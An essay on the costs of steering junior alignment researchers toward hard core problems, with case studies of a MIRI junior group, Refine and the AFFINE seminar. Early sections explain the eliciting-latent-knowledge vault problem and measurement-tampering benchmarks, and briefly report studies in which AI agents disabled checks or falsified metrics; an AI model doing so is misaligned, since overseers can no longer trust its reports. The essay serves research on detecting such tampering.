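# The costs of steering junior researchers toward the hardest problems in AI alignment

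## Why some mentors send newcomers to the hardest problems

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and keep doing so once the systems are more capable than the people who check their work. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that there were about 600 full-time technical researchers, up from about 300 in 2022, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and a fair amount of guesswork.

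Junior researchers come to AI alignment from degrees in computer science, mathematics or physics, from software engineering, and occasionally from an academic career in another subject. Many start with a fellowship, a paid training programme that usually lasts one to six months, in which they do research, often under a mentor. MATS runs a well-known fellowship in Berkeley and London, which most recently lasted ten weeks. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows needed no earlier experience in AI safety and could expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has taken more than 200 people since early 2025 through a four-month fellowship that aims at a public output such as a paper. For newcomers interested in theory, Iliad (2026) announced eleven-week fellowships in applied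 mathematics for alignment.

The mentor is an experienced researcher who proposes projects or approves the fellow's own idea, then meets the fellow regularly to discuss the work. The mentor's opinion about which problems matter carries a lot of weight, because a beginner has little basis for overruling an expert and ten weeks leave little time to change direction. Some mentors think the safety of advanced AI depends on certain hard problems, and that newcomers should go straight to those and skip the ones that ordinary effort can solve.

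### A core problem and a tractable relative

Researchers call a problem "core" if they think people must solve it before very capable AI can be safe. They disagree about which problems qualify, but many would accept the one described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley.

Suppose a diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and an AI model has learned to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. The owners choose actions after which the model predicts that the cameras will still show the diamond. This usually works, but a thief could swap the diamond for a fake or rig the cameras, and the footage would look the same. A good predictor has to account for the rigging to get the footage right, so information about the theft exists somewhere in its internal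 computation, but the owners see only the footage.

The obvious remedy is to train the model to answer "is the diamond still there?", with people supplying the correct answers for many cases. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the original report's distinction between two possible results of this training. A "direct translator" reports the information the model holds, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence. Wherever people can judge a case correctly, the two give the same answer and so earn the same score. They differ only when the cameras mislead, and then the footage also fools the people who supply the answers. Adding another camera doesn't solve the problem, because that camera can be rigged too.

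Engineers usually make a system safe by watching it fail and fixing the fault. If its sensors have been tampered with, engineers cannot see the failure or tell when a repair has failed. Christiano and colleagues thought this problem was central to many aspects of alignment. Mild forms of tampering already occur. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which AI agents cheated in their test environments, for instance by disabling checks or falsifying intermediate metrics.

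A problem is tractable for a researcher if they can make progress on it in the time available, using methods they know or can learn. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into a project of this kind. They generated thousands of short Python programs in which a "vault" is a list that starts with a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and then three measurements record the shine of the shiniest item, the hardness of the hardest, and whether the printed list contains the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is present although it is gone. For example, the robber may leave behind a rock of equal hardness while other code overwrites the other two checks.

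The model's training data included 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which were unlabelled fake positives. The task was to give real positives higher scores than fake ones. Since the researchers had written the code templates, they knew which positives were fake and could grade any technique. Across this and three other datasets, their techniques beat simple baselines in most cases but fell short of the maximum. In the original problem, the vault's owners have no correct answers to check against. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's post accompanying the paper, argued that tampering has structural features that might make detecting it considerably easier than eliciting a model's knowledge in general.

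A research problem can be tractable even when the methods tested on it fail. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a project with authors from MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques for getting true answers from language models when people cannot check them. They built datasets with difficult features that real cases would probably have. Some contained public statements with both a factual rating and a political leaning, and most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. No technique did reliably well on any of the challenges, which is a usable negative result.

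Both projects are empirical research, which relies mainly on experiments on existing AI models. Conceptual research relies mainly on reasoning, definition and proof, with few or no experiments, and ARC worked on the vault problem largely in that way. Carlsmith (2025) draws the line a little differently in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, grouping mathematics with the ordinary sciences because there are strong methods for checking proofs, and keeping "conceptual" for work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Core problems attract a good deal of conceptual research, but experiments can also bear on them.

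### The argument for starting with the obstacle

Two researchers who have tried to train newcomers make the fullest case for this approach. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and abstraction, opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Streetlighting means choosing problems because they are easy to work on. Wentworth believes the large majority of AI safety researchers do this, partly because people with visible results tend to be the ones who stay.

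The 2025 headcount loosely fits this picture. Many people who speak of the core mean agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, beliefs and planning are in any capable agent. The agent foundations organisations still active had about eight full-time people in total, out of some 600. The count cannot show why everyone else chose other work, and agent foundations is only one candidate for the core.

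Wentworth grants that the popularity of the easy problems doesn't show that work on them is useless, since they could turn out to be the right ones. His argument therefore also depends on the premise that solving them leaves the real obstacle in place. Suppose that safe AI requires solutions to problems A, B and C, and nobody knows how to begin on C. Years of progress on A are then useless unless someone also solves C. Wentworth was already making this point to people with project ideas in 2022. In his experience, most of them looked for a clever way to avoid the hard part, such as leaving it to some future AI, and when that failed the field was no closer to a solution. His 2024 essay mostly assumes this premise and refers doubters to older posts.

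Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the problem, is harsher. In the discussion under *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), he compares the task to reaching the moon with ancient Greek technology, and most current alignment research to making nicer naked-eye sketches of the moon. He considers agent foundations only somewhat better, likening most of it to mathematicians playing around, which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time.

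Benson-Tilsen also argues that everyone starts out by taking background assumptions from other people, and that researchers often go for years without questioning them. By then they are "too stuck into a research life" that depends on those assumptions. He would have beginners invent a complete proposal for a safe and useful AI, find the fundamental reason it cannot work, and do this about five times before turning to something else. A person who studies only one component can always suppose that some other component deals with the hard part. If habits and careers set early, and most people drift toward easier work, then it is easiest to point someone at the obstacle when they are starting out.

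The claim about habits has little support. Benson-Tilsen bases it on his own experience and warns that he gives his advice without evidence or justification.

He also attaches conditions that are easily lost when the advice is repeated. He does not especially recommend that anyone attempt the core. He thinks it is more important to stop research that makes AI more capable, and that enhancing human intelligence is a better investment than alignment research. He thinks people who mainly want a job should look elsewhere, and that those who do attempt the core should keep ways to back out and can balance the hard work with work that outsiders recognise more easily.

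Wentworth also restricts the advice to people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, which he writes is necessary to get any traction on the core. He has found no substitute for years of technical study. By his account, the typical science undergraduate who enters the field is the wrong person to send. One reviewer of the essay replied that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, which would reduce the mismatch but hardly eliminate it.

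### Intractable for whom, and by when

"Intractable" covers at least three situations, and the newcomer pays differently in each.

A hard problem may be impossible for anyone to solve. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a plan to explain, in terms of a model's internal workings, why the diamond in the vault normally appears on camera, and then test whether the same explanation covers a new case. The plan needs a precise definition of "explanation", a way to apply it, and a way to find the explanations. ARC wrote that there was a good chance the last step would not be possible, by this plan or any other. If it isn't, more training would not help the person working on it. A proof of impossibility would be a real result, but a researcher who merely fails to find a method has no such proof and has lost the years spent looking.

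Or the problem may be intractable for this person now, which is Wentworth's point about the physics postdoc. The harm then comes largely from bad timing. The same person might make headway after several years of study, or someone else might make headway today. A beginner who starts too early loses months and may also wrongly conclude that he or she has no talent for research.

Finally, a problem may be too hard to solve in the time left. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, an essay on how to choose a research direction, argues that almost any starting point would lead to a solution given unlimited time. Very abstract work may connect with real systems too late, and very concrete work may generalise too late. Benson-Tilsen has the same worry about ordinary science, which he calls great but too slow. This mostly harms the world. The researcher may have a satisfying career, with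 good papers and growing skill, and still produce the answer too late for it to be useful.

Newcomers face a second, much shorter deadline. A question that a capable person could settle in three years is still intractable within a ten-week fellowship, and the failure hurts the fellow regardless of what happens with AI. In the eighth week without progress, being stuck feels much the same whatever the reason. But depending on the reason, the sensible response may be to abandon the problem, study more, pick a faster route, or find longer funding.

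### Whether easier work reaches the core

Many researchers reject the premise that solving tractable problems does nothing to solve the core problem. Another reviewer of Wentworth's essay considers much of what he calls streetlighting to be correct prioritisation by tractability. If work on present systems does help with the core problem, choosing a problem one can make progress on is good judgement.

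ARC, which popularized the vault problem, also listed toy versions for others to try alongside its theory. In one, a robot pushes rocks around a grid where a diamond rests on a pressure plate in view of two cameras, and a robber wakes after 200 steps. ARC expected such cases to be relatively easy, to the point that ordinary training would probably distinguish honest footage from tampered footage. But it thought that a solution by its own method, which examines the mechanism inside the model, would be fairly likely to carry over to harder cases. The value of the toy problem therefore depends on how a researcher solves it, and a newcomer would need someone to point that out.

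Carlsmith gives a different reason. People can evaluate empirical alignment research fairly well, so they may be able to hand much of it to AI systems safely. Those systems could then do a lot of work on the tools that conceptual alignment research requires, such as methods for supervising AI and detecting deliberate deception. This is close to the detour that Wentworth objects to, and Carlsmith lists many ways it could fail, including lack of time. The history of AI gives his view some support. Critics long held that neural networks matched surface patterns and missed the essence of language, but the networks overtook the approaches that aimed at that essence directly.

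Much of the disagreement is about whether partial success has value. If a nearly aligned superintelligence is as deadly as an unaligned one, progress on easier problems is worthless without a solution to the hardest one, and the mentors are right to be impatient. But if partial solutions lower the risk, give researchers more time, or help solve the hardest problem, the same work has value even if nobody ever solves the whole of alignment. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* makes the related point that the same project can look hopelessly abstract to one researcher and like playing with toys to another, depending on how each expects dangerous AI to arise.

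No experiment is likely to settle that soon, and a mentor could be right about the core and still give a particular beginner bad advice. A beginner who follows the advice could get stuck, learn little, have nothing to show for the work, lose funding or a career, or become discouraged.

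## What happened in three groups that worked on core problems

Three groups of newcomers have tried something close to what these mentors recommend, and the people involved wrote candidly about it. Six junior researchers worked on the foundations of alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, in 2022 and 2023. Five people spent three months of 2022 in a programme called Refine, trying to come up with their own research agendas. In spring 2026, thirty people spent a month studying the hardest parts of alignment at AFFINE, a seminar held at a Czech chateau.

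### Six junior researchers at MIRI

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written dialogue on an online forum, gives the fullest account of the MIRI group. Kwa was a member of the group from September 2022 to September 2023. Bird Concept and Raemon, who write under user names, asked him questions, and three other members later added their views.

The first team was Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Kwa. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen came from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Barnett came closest to Wentworth's standard of a physics postdoc. He had a master's degree in physics and had published research on quantum optics and quantum fluids, according to MIRI's *Peter Barnett* page. According to Kwa, nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience, and many had only been through MATS.

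Their mentor was Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. The project began with his idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI becomes more capable and its abilities may carry over to new kinds of situations while its good behaviour does not. Barnett recalled that the group first looked for ways this would break existing alignment proposals, and for ways around those failures. They thought they might eventually write a reference paper on the subject. Then they tried to learn how Soares saw the problem. As Barnett understood him, Soares believed that people could not even see the failures without understanding how thinking works, so the project drifted toward studying cognition. By the end, its goal was to find fundamental insights about idealised agents that choose actions by their consequences.

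Barnett later got the impression that Soares had considered cognition the goal all along. Barnett did not remember the group starting with that goal, and thought they would have picked better problems early on if they had. He guessed that Soares either wanted to see whether they would find good directions on their own, or believed that telling people what to do goes badly.

Much of the group's work was false starts. They would examine a problem or an angle on it, decide that it was intractable or not what they really wanted, and drop it after a few days to a few months. Some of this work was on older, rule-based AI. They read a few papers and wrote from scratch a solver that searches for values that make a logical formula true, but Kwa thought they could have looked further into neighbouring fields such as logic.

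Gillen described one line of work that he considered fairly typical. He wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that could improve its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal means. He started with an agent whose picture of the world is a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Such an agent can sometimes replace one part of the network with a more detailed version and leave the goal unchanged. Barnett noticed that the agent could not plan to gather evidence. The next attempts to repair the model led to a harder problem: the agent would have to model its own future planning.

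The group repeatedly patched the model, then worked through small examples on paper until they found the next fault. Along the way they stumbled on the reasons for some of MIRI's older work, such as logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Gillen came to understand that work better and respect it more. The exercise produced no insights new to other people, and many problems remained.

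Soares talked with the group for about four hours a day in one week out of six. If he did so on five days, that averages more than three hours a week, shared among the group, while a MATS fellow can expect at least one hour a week. The group therefore got a fair amount of mentoring, but with long gaps. If it set off in a poor direction the day after Soares left, it could continue for five weeks before he saw the work. Barnett thought the group often lost several months to things that Soares did not consider promising. A text channel stayed open in between but was less useful. Kwa would have preferred a short weekly meeting, which Soares said would demand more of him.

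The meetings were also difficult. Kwa told Bird Concept and colleagues that Soares thought in concepts nobody else used and often explained them with strange analogies. Soares became visibly distressed when he believed someone had misunderstood, and Kwa thought this taught the group to voice less disagreement. Kwa had many objections to Soares's picture of the world and suspected Soares could talk him out of about a third of them, but he was afraid to raise them all. Barnett also found the conversations uncomfortable and thought the two sides often talked past each other.

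Kwa was frustrated by the lack of concrete problems and asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the main direction. They came up with two ideas. One was to build a system with readable inner workings that could solve Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress. When he went back for advice, Soares said he had never been very excited about either and had only thought they might not be totally useless.

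Soares remembered it a little differently. He said Kwa kept asking how he could learn abstract skills by studying the inner workings of a small language model, and Soares kept answering that he did not know. Soares told him to go ahead if he felt there was something to learn, because he was trying to teach Kwa how to follow his own curiosity. By both accounts, Kwa spent months on two easier projects that his mentor did not believe in, so their failure is weak evidence about easier projects in general.

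Secrecy made it harder for the group to get outside help. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas because he thought they were close to insights that could make AI more capable. According to Kwa, he saw some benefit in sharing them with the group but judged its chance of success too low to justify the risk. The ideas he did share were to stay inside the group unless he approved. Members could decide for themselves whether to share their own ideas, but they were there to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so it was hard to tell whose ideas were whose. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which insights had led to which, and this discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares later described the rules differently. He wrote that he had made the agreement with Hebbar, that the others owed their discretion to Hebbar's judgement, and that he had tried several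 times to tell the whole team this.

In the discussion that followed, a member of the group roughly estimated the risk that Soares's way of thinking would spread and help make AI more capable. The member guessed a 15% chance that it would be useful for this. If it was, there was perhaps a 15% chance that it would spread even if the group took care, and a 50% chance if they talked to lots of people. That made the overall risk roughly 2% to 8%. Earlier, with more confidence in the methods, the member would have put the first figure at 45%, which gives about 7% to 23%. So a group with little prospect of a breakthrough could do more harm than good by talking. The case for secrecy also weakened as the work stalled, because methods that achieved less were less likely to help make AI more capable if they leaked.

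Kwa concluded that the group had been overly cautious. Shortly before the dialogue, an outside researcher had pointed out to the group so many problems with their work that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for them to expect easy discoveries.

### Four members' verdicts, and their mentor's

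The group never wrote its reference paper on the sharp left turn, and Kwa came to think that the term did not describe a well-defined failure. He was "pretty underwhelmed" by the year's output. In March 2023 he had cut back to quarter time after realising that the project was not generating enough concrete problems. Without them, the group had hardly any feedback loops for trying something, learning whether it worked and adjusting. He blamed the group's inexperience, Soares's eccentric methods and the difficulty of communicating with him.

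Kwa thought the year had some value because he had learned to think more concretely about cognition, the main skill Soares was trying to teach. But he felt the group had learned very little from the directions it abandoned as intractable or irrelevant, and he now thought people needed far more experience to have a hope of succeeding in this area. For practice, he would have chosen problems they could solve at least half the time. He felt annoyed or angry but did not much resent Soares, who he thought had acted rationally given his beliefs.

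Gillen, who joined the dialogue to push back, had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life. He found Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems odd, since they were there to learn to turn vague confusion into concrete problems, and he thought they had done so quite a number of times. He also thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable. He found Soares's help in the last few months incredibly valuable, because Soares had looked over their research, pointed out where it was going wrong and taught them to spot similar mistakes. But he agreed that poor communication had roughly halved the project's speed, and that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment.

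Hebbar did not miss concrete problems either. He was still working on a direction he had started around the end of June, which he said would not have existed without Soares's mentorship. He thought he was more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended problems that rest on an intuition about what the problem is. He added that someone can have enough of that intuition to work on such a problem and still be unable to pass it on. If he is right, a mentor who finds a core problem workable may steer a student toward it without being able to give the student the intuition it requires.

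Barnett placed himself between Kwa and Gillen. He was disappointed by the lack of progress and called the project a failure, but he also felt "like much less of an idiot" when thinking about alignment. He could now explain why Soares would expect a given proposal to fail, a skill he did not think people could learn from MIRI's published work alone. The value of that skill depends on whether Soares is right. Barnett was still working out what he himself believed, and whether the technical problem was so hard that he should turn to communication and politics.

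Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Kwa worked full time only until March. Gillen arrived in May, and Barnett noticed a sudden improvement around June, when the group finally understood what Soares wanted from them and began trying to learn specific research methods. So Gillen and Hebbar were mostly praising months when Kwa worked part time. For the original members, the best period began about nine months in, long after a ten-week fellowship would have ended. But Gillen benefited almost at once, without those nine months. His earlier work on similar topics with Larsen may have helped, but his experience suggests that better mentoring did more good than the long struggle before it.

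The members wrote to Soares only after writing most of the dialogue. He said he only skimmed it but thought it lacked some context. Hebbar had earlier shown him some attempts to think concretely about the sharp left turn. Soares was not convinced by the arguments but found them more concrete than what he usually saw. Hebbar then suggested that Soares mentor him and some friends. Soares was happy to give them money but reluctant to give them much of his attention, and they settled on occasional attention, which he described as a "sad/grudging shot". He also wrote that his hopes were not what drove the project.

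Kwa had known that Soares's time would be limited. He joined because Hebbar impressed him and because he saw a small chance that Hebbar's work with Soares would be a very large success. He did not think the group would have done better alone, since without Soares nothing would have set them apart from other junior researchers. The MIRI group is an awkward example of steering because its members volunteered to work on a hard problem, with a mentor who had told them he would rarely be there, and nobody had talked them out of easier work.

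Most of them now do something else. According to METR's *Thomas Kwa* page, Kwa went back to MATS to study the inner workings of AI models and then joined METR, which measures what AI agents can do. There he became the first author of a widely discussed paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which proposed rating an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long people typically take. Filan (2026), interviewing co-author David Rein in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, introduced the paper as probably Rein's best-known work among people concerned about existential risk from AI. Kwa had said at the end of his time at MIRI that he wanted projects with better feedback loops, and measuring models on tasks with known human times provides them.

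The year may have set these six back, but it did not shut them out of the field. Barnett stayed at MIRI but moved to its Technical Governance Team. Hebbar and Lucassen work at Redwood Research, the non-profit that produced the measurement-tampering benchmarks. Their MATS profile pages, *Vivek Hebbar* and *James Lucassen*, list controlling AI models and studying deceptive ones among their interests. Larsen left MIRI to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and later became a researcher at the AI Futures Project, according to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*. Gillen stayed closest to the original subject. On his profile page, *Jeremy Gillen*, he describes his independent research as vaguely agent foundations. It concerns how to find the things people care about among an AI's own concepts.

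### Refine

Refine tried to solve the mentoring problem in nearly the opposite way. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran it from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund. Refine's founder, Adam Shimi, explained the plan in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought that no existing approach to alignment offered a full solution, so the field needed more people working on the problem from different angles. But newcomers to conceptual research usually learned it from an established researcher and absorbed that person's way of seeing the problem, which also worries Benson-Tilsen. People who started alone avoided this but got almost no feedback.

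Shimi also disagreed with Wentworth about who could do the work. He said candidates and organisers were wrong to believe that a conceptual researcher had to master mathematics and philosophy, know machine learning and read all the earlier literature. He thought a lot of good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy. When choosing people, he ranked resourcefulness and unusual ideas ahead of an understanding of alignment.

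He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two of them had deep experience in the field, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was relatively new to it. Conjecture paid them a stipend and covered travel and housing, first in France and then in London.

The plan began with two weeks of reading and debate on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study, followed by ten weeks of short cycles. In each cycle, a participant would explore an idea and discuss its assumptions, interesting parts and failings with Shimi, a general mentor who had no agenda of his own for them to join. If the idea led nowhere or was not a priority, the participant wrote it up and started on another. If it looked promising, the next cycle took up the questions it had raised. Unlike the MIRI group, these five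 had a procedure for dropping an idea while keeping a record of it, and a mentor whose main job was to respond to their ideas.

Shimi worried about how constant judgement affects people doing this sort of work. He planned to evaluate candidates when he selected them and the programme when it was over, and to think only about how to help in between. Five established researchers, including Wentworth, agreed to give their opinion on some of the results.

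Shimi wanted the programme to produce new conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas", comparable to people like Wentworth or Christiano. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, written a few weeks after the programme finished, he reported that none of the five participants had met this goal. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these did not differ radically from established approaches. One was still building an agenda. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, the work of bringing people into alignment and supporting them. The fifth felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

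The programme did well by other measures. The five participants published about 25 posts in three months on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and Shimi found some of the posts exciting. Several outside researchers told him that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though some participants had already worked in the field. Other outside researchers were negative. In the leaving survey, all five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions.

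Conjecture gave several explanations for the missed target, but did not say that the participants had aimed too high. Shimi had advertised on the usual websites and chat groups, so he drew similar people and could not have found a linguist or a sociologist that way. He had wanted people who were keen to start on conceptual work at once, could handle the strain of independent research, produced their own ideas and learned from mistakes. Most of the five participants did well by these criteria, but each needed to improve on at least one. He also thought the programme should have begun with a broad tour of existing research and with exercises in finding holes in theories of alignment. Participants reached a deep understanding too late for most of the mentoring to build on it.

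Shimi did not run a second cohort, partly because other programmes had started to do some of the same work. He had also come to distrust the goal of training people to find new directions, because it left the next generation to answer the hard question of what needs doing. He preferred to work on that question himself.

In a later forum discussion, a commenter who had talked to Shimi about Refine thought he had judged it too harshly, because even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a wholly new direction, and variations on existing approaches would be the most common kind of success. Another participant suggested asking instead whether established researchers thought the newcomers were well on their way to something promising. Both agreed that three months was too short.

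The commenter has a good case. Only a handful of people in the field fitted Shimi's description, and most of them had spent years getting there. A score of zero was to be expected after twelve weeks, and is little evidence that the participants wasted their time. But it does show that such a goal is badly suited to a fellowship. Refine had frequent feedback, public writing and a mentor who wanted the job, and its founder still reported that it had failed on the one measure he had set.

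### The AFFINE seminar

The organisers of AFFINE chose not to demand research results. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), their funding proposal, asked for $179,520 to run a month-long seminar, or about $5,000 for each of the 35 participants then planned. The organisers hoped to extend it into a year-long fellowship for about ten of them. They thought it very likely that even the full year would produce no clearly promising research. They would be disappointed only if the project failed to produce promising people who deeply understood the problem.

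Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the programme and selected the participants, had been a research fellow under Benson-Tilsen. Benson-Tilsen recommended the project to funders but warned that its showcases, in which participants would present what they had learned, could create pressure to "publish or perish". He suggested announcing that a presentation could earn full marks for describing a basic question, the time spent thinking about it and the reasons why the obvious answers were unsatisfying. One of the organisers replied that participants would by default present a topic they had learned well enough to teach, which did not have to be new.

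Johannes Mayer, who later served as a mentor at the seminar, doubted that the organisers knew how to teach research at all. When he had tried to teach alignment research himself, he could not get people to seriously attempt the hard problems. They got distracted by an attractive, tractable problem or went off to study something like linear algebra, which, he wrote, may be difficult but at least has a clear path. Bagiński answered that the organisers knew about this danger and would put a lot of effort into teaching the skills, though he did not expect most people to acquire them.

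AFFINE's call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, offered thirty free places at the chateau of Hostačov from 28 April to 28 May, with food and lodging. A private donor paid for the seminar. The organisers particularly wanted people who had not yet engaged with alignment in depth, and cared more about honest thinking and fast learning than about prior knowledge. So many people applied that the organisers added an online version, which Bagiński and Roberts announced in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*.

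Participants were to pick a topic that might matter for aligning superintelligent AI, read about it, discuss it, and then consolidate what they had learned by teaching others, often one to one. The organisers expected about eight hours of this on weekdays. In practice, AFFINE scheduled talks and workshops on four days of the week and sessions run by participants on two. The organisers built an app where people could mark the topics they were willing to explain. Mentors, including Linsefors from the Refine cohort, came and went, but participants learned mostly from each other. The organisers had decided that there were too few good mentors for the usual arrangement and that having a single mentor discourages independence.

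Most of AFFINE's thirty participants had a background in science or engineering, and their familiarity with alignment varied. The organisers told them that nobody would judge them on output or on how many concepts they mastered. According to the organisers' retrospective, the participants did not believe this and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted, because people elsewhere do judge each other on results.

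According to one participant, the organisers called a mandatory meeting halfway through and told everyone to stop. They said there was far too much focus on legible output, meaning results that someone outside the project can recognise and judge. The organisers had first tried to design the right incentives, but now they stated the goal directly. Participants were there to work on ambitious theory, not on anything empirical or anything they could make significant headway on in a month, and they only had to look in the right direction.

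The participants had some reason to doubt the earlier assurance. If funding was available, the organisers would choose about ten of them for the year-long fellowship, partly on how well each worked with others. The organisers had picked that criterion to limit rivalry, but anyone who hoped for a place still had to make a good impression for a month.

The organisers believed they had eventually succeeded. They admitted they could not measure how freely people had been thinking, but pointed to the whiteboards that participants kept refilling when they could have been writing papers. One participant, Haru Kim, praised the chance to think deeply about fundamental questions "without asking for immediate output".

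A month later, participants rated how strongly they would recommend the seminar at an average of 9.1 out of 10. They rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6, on their long-term productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1. On average they were still in touch with 7.3 people from the seminar, and they had followed through on most of the plans they made there. AFFINE's organisers published these figures but added that the numbers do not matter, and that staring at them for too long is a way of fooling oneself.

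Some participants planned to go into policy work or public communication rather than research. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in their selection, but changed their minds when these participants said the seminar had been much more useful to them than events about governance. This supports the organisers' hope of producing people who can explain the problem, but it is little evidence of whether a month on core problems makes anyone better at solving them.

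The organisers have scheduled a second seminar for January. They plan to state its purpose clearly from the start, introduce the hard problems earlier, give each participant a regular mentor, and leave more time unscheduled. They still want to run a longer fellowship, which Benson-Tilsen had urged funders to pay for from the beginning. He thinks people need several years, with little feedback on the way, to learn how to approach the core problems, and that without a longer fellowship much of what they learn in a month may go to waste.

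### Small groups and tangled causes

These cases involve 41 people, all of whom had chosen this kind of work. People who want to spend a month on the foundations of alignment will probably enjoy it more than a beginner whose mentor talked them into it. Nobody has followed a similar group that spent the same time on tractable projects. The Refine participants said the programme was more useful than the alternative, but they had only imagined the alternative. Kwa had a related difficulty in judging his own progress. He had a much better view of alignment than a year before, but the whole field had acquired more concrete research directions in the meantime, so he might have improved wherever he worked.

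Participants' approval is weak evidence about the research a programme produces. All five people at Refine recommended it highly, but its founder scored it at zero. AFFINE's ratings could be just as sincere even if no research comes of it, which is roughly what the organisers had predicted. A fair test would look at what the participants have done after two or three years, but the seminar only ended in May.

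The MIRI case is the most detailed of the three, and its causes are the hardest to separate. The problem was hard, the mentor was absent five weeks out of six, conversations with him went badly, and the secrecy rules discouraged the group from asking anyone else. These troubles made each other worse. A researcher who can run an experiment does not need a mentor to find out that an idea is wrong, so Soares's absences would have done less damage on an empirical project. An outsider might also have warned the group about its direction months earlier if its members had felt free to talk. Separating the effects of the problem's difficulty from the effects of how MIRI ran the project would require giving a similar group the same problem with weekly meetings and no secrecy. Refine came closest to those conditions, but its participants chose their own problems and had only three months.

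## How a problem without a first step stops work

A hard problem can stop a newcomer even when the mentoring is good and nobody is keeping secrets. Often the newcomer makes some progress first. They read about the problem, see why the obvious solutions fail, and come to understand the difficulty fairly well. Then they look for a line of attack, meaning a first step that someone could try now and learn from, and don't find one.

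Some people freeze at this point. Others try one direction after another and abandon each, as the MIRI group did. Others drift back to an easier problem and still believe it is the original one. A few decide that they have no way to start on the problem and leave. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth invents a newcomer called Alice who spends a few months on the vault problem, learns why it is hard, and moves to technical governance. He thinks she judged her situation correctly.

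Core problems tend to lack a first step because people often state them as something missing. "Nobody knows what is going on inside a large neural network" is an important complaint, but it doesn't give a researcher a first step. A task such as "find a way to edit a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data" specifies what to start with, what to produce and roughly how to check the result. Getting from the complaint to the task is called deconfusion, which means turning a vague puzzle into questions precise enough to answer. By Kwa's account, the MIRI group never got past this stage.

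### Tractable and relevant at once

Kwa told Bird Concept and colleagues that some research fields are harder than others because a line of attack must be both tractable, so that the researcher can make progress, and relevant, so that the progress helps with the problem that matters. Work that fails either condition is useless, which is why Kwa called the field "super unforgiving."

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one idea in five is tractable, one in five is relevant, and the two properties are independent. Then only one idea in twenty-five (1/5 × 1/5) is both tractable and relevant, and so usable. If it takes three weeks to test an idea, a researcher would expect to wait 25 × 3 = 75 weeks for a usable one, compared with 15 weeks for one that only had to be tractable.

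Luck matters a great deal here. A ten-week fellowship has room for three tests, and the chance that all three fail is (24/25)³, or about 88%. After 17 tests, or 51 weeks, the chance of having found nothing is still about 50%. After two years it is about 25%. Researchers who have found nothing by then could be just as able as those who succeeded in the first month.

Assuming that ease and importance are independent may be too generous. Other people have had years to pick out the ideas that are both easy and important, so many of the easy ideas left may be ones nobody thought worth doing. If only one tractable idea in ten is relevant, the wait doubles to 150 weeks. But a new tool or a new kind of AI model can make important questions easy to study. If half of all tractable ideas were relevant, the wait would fall to 30 weeks. Much of the disagreement over streetlighting is about what fraction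 of tractable ideas are relevant, which Wentworth thinks is tiny and his critics think is sizable.

A mentor who can judge relevance in a day would cut the average wait from 75 weeks to 20. The newcomer would still go through 25 ideas on average, which takes five weeks at one idea per working day. But only five of them would be relevant, and testing those for tractability takes another 15 weeks. This assumes that the mentor is right about what is relevant, and experienced theorists disagree about that. If the mentor is wrong, the newcomer just arrives sooner at a direction that doesn't help.

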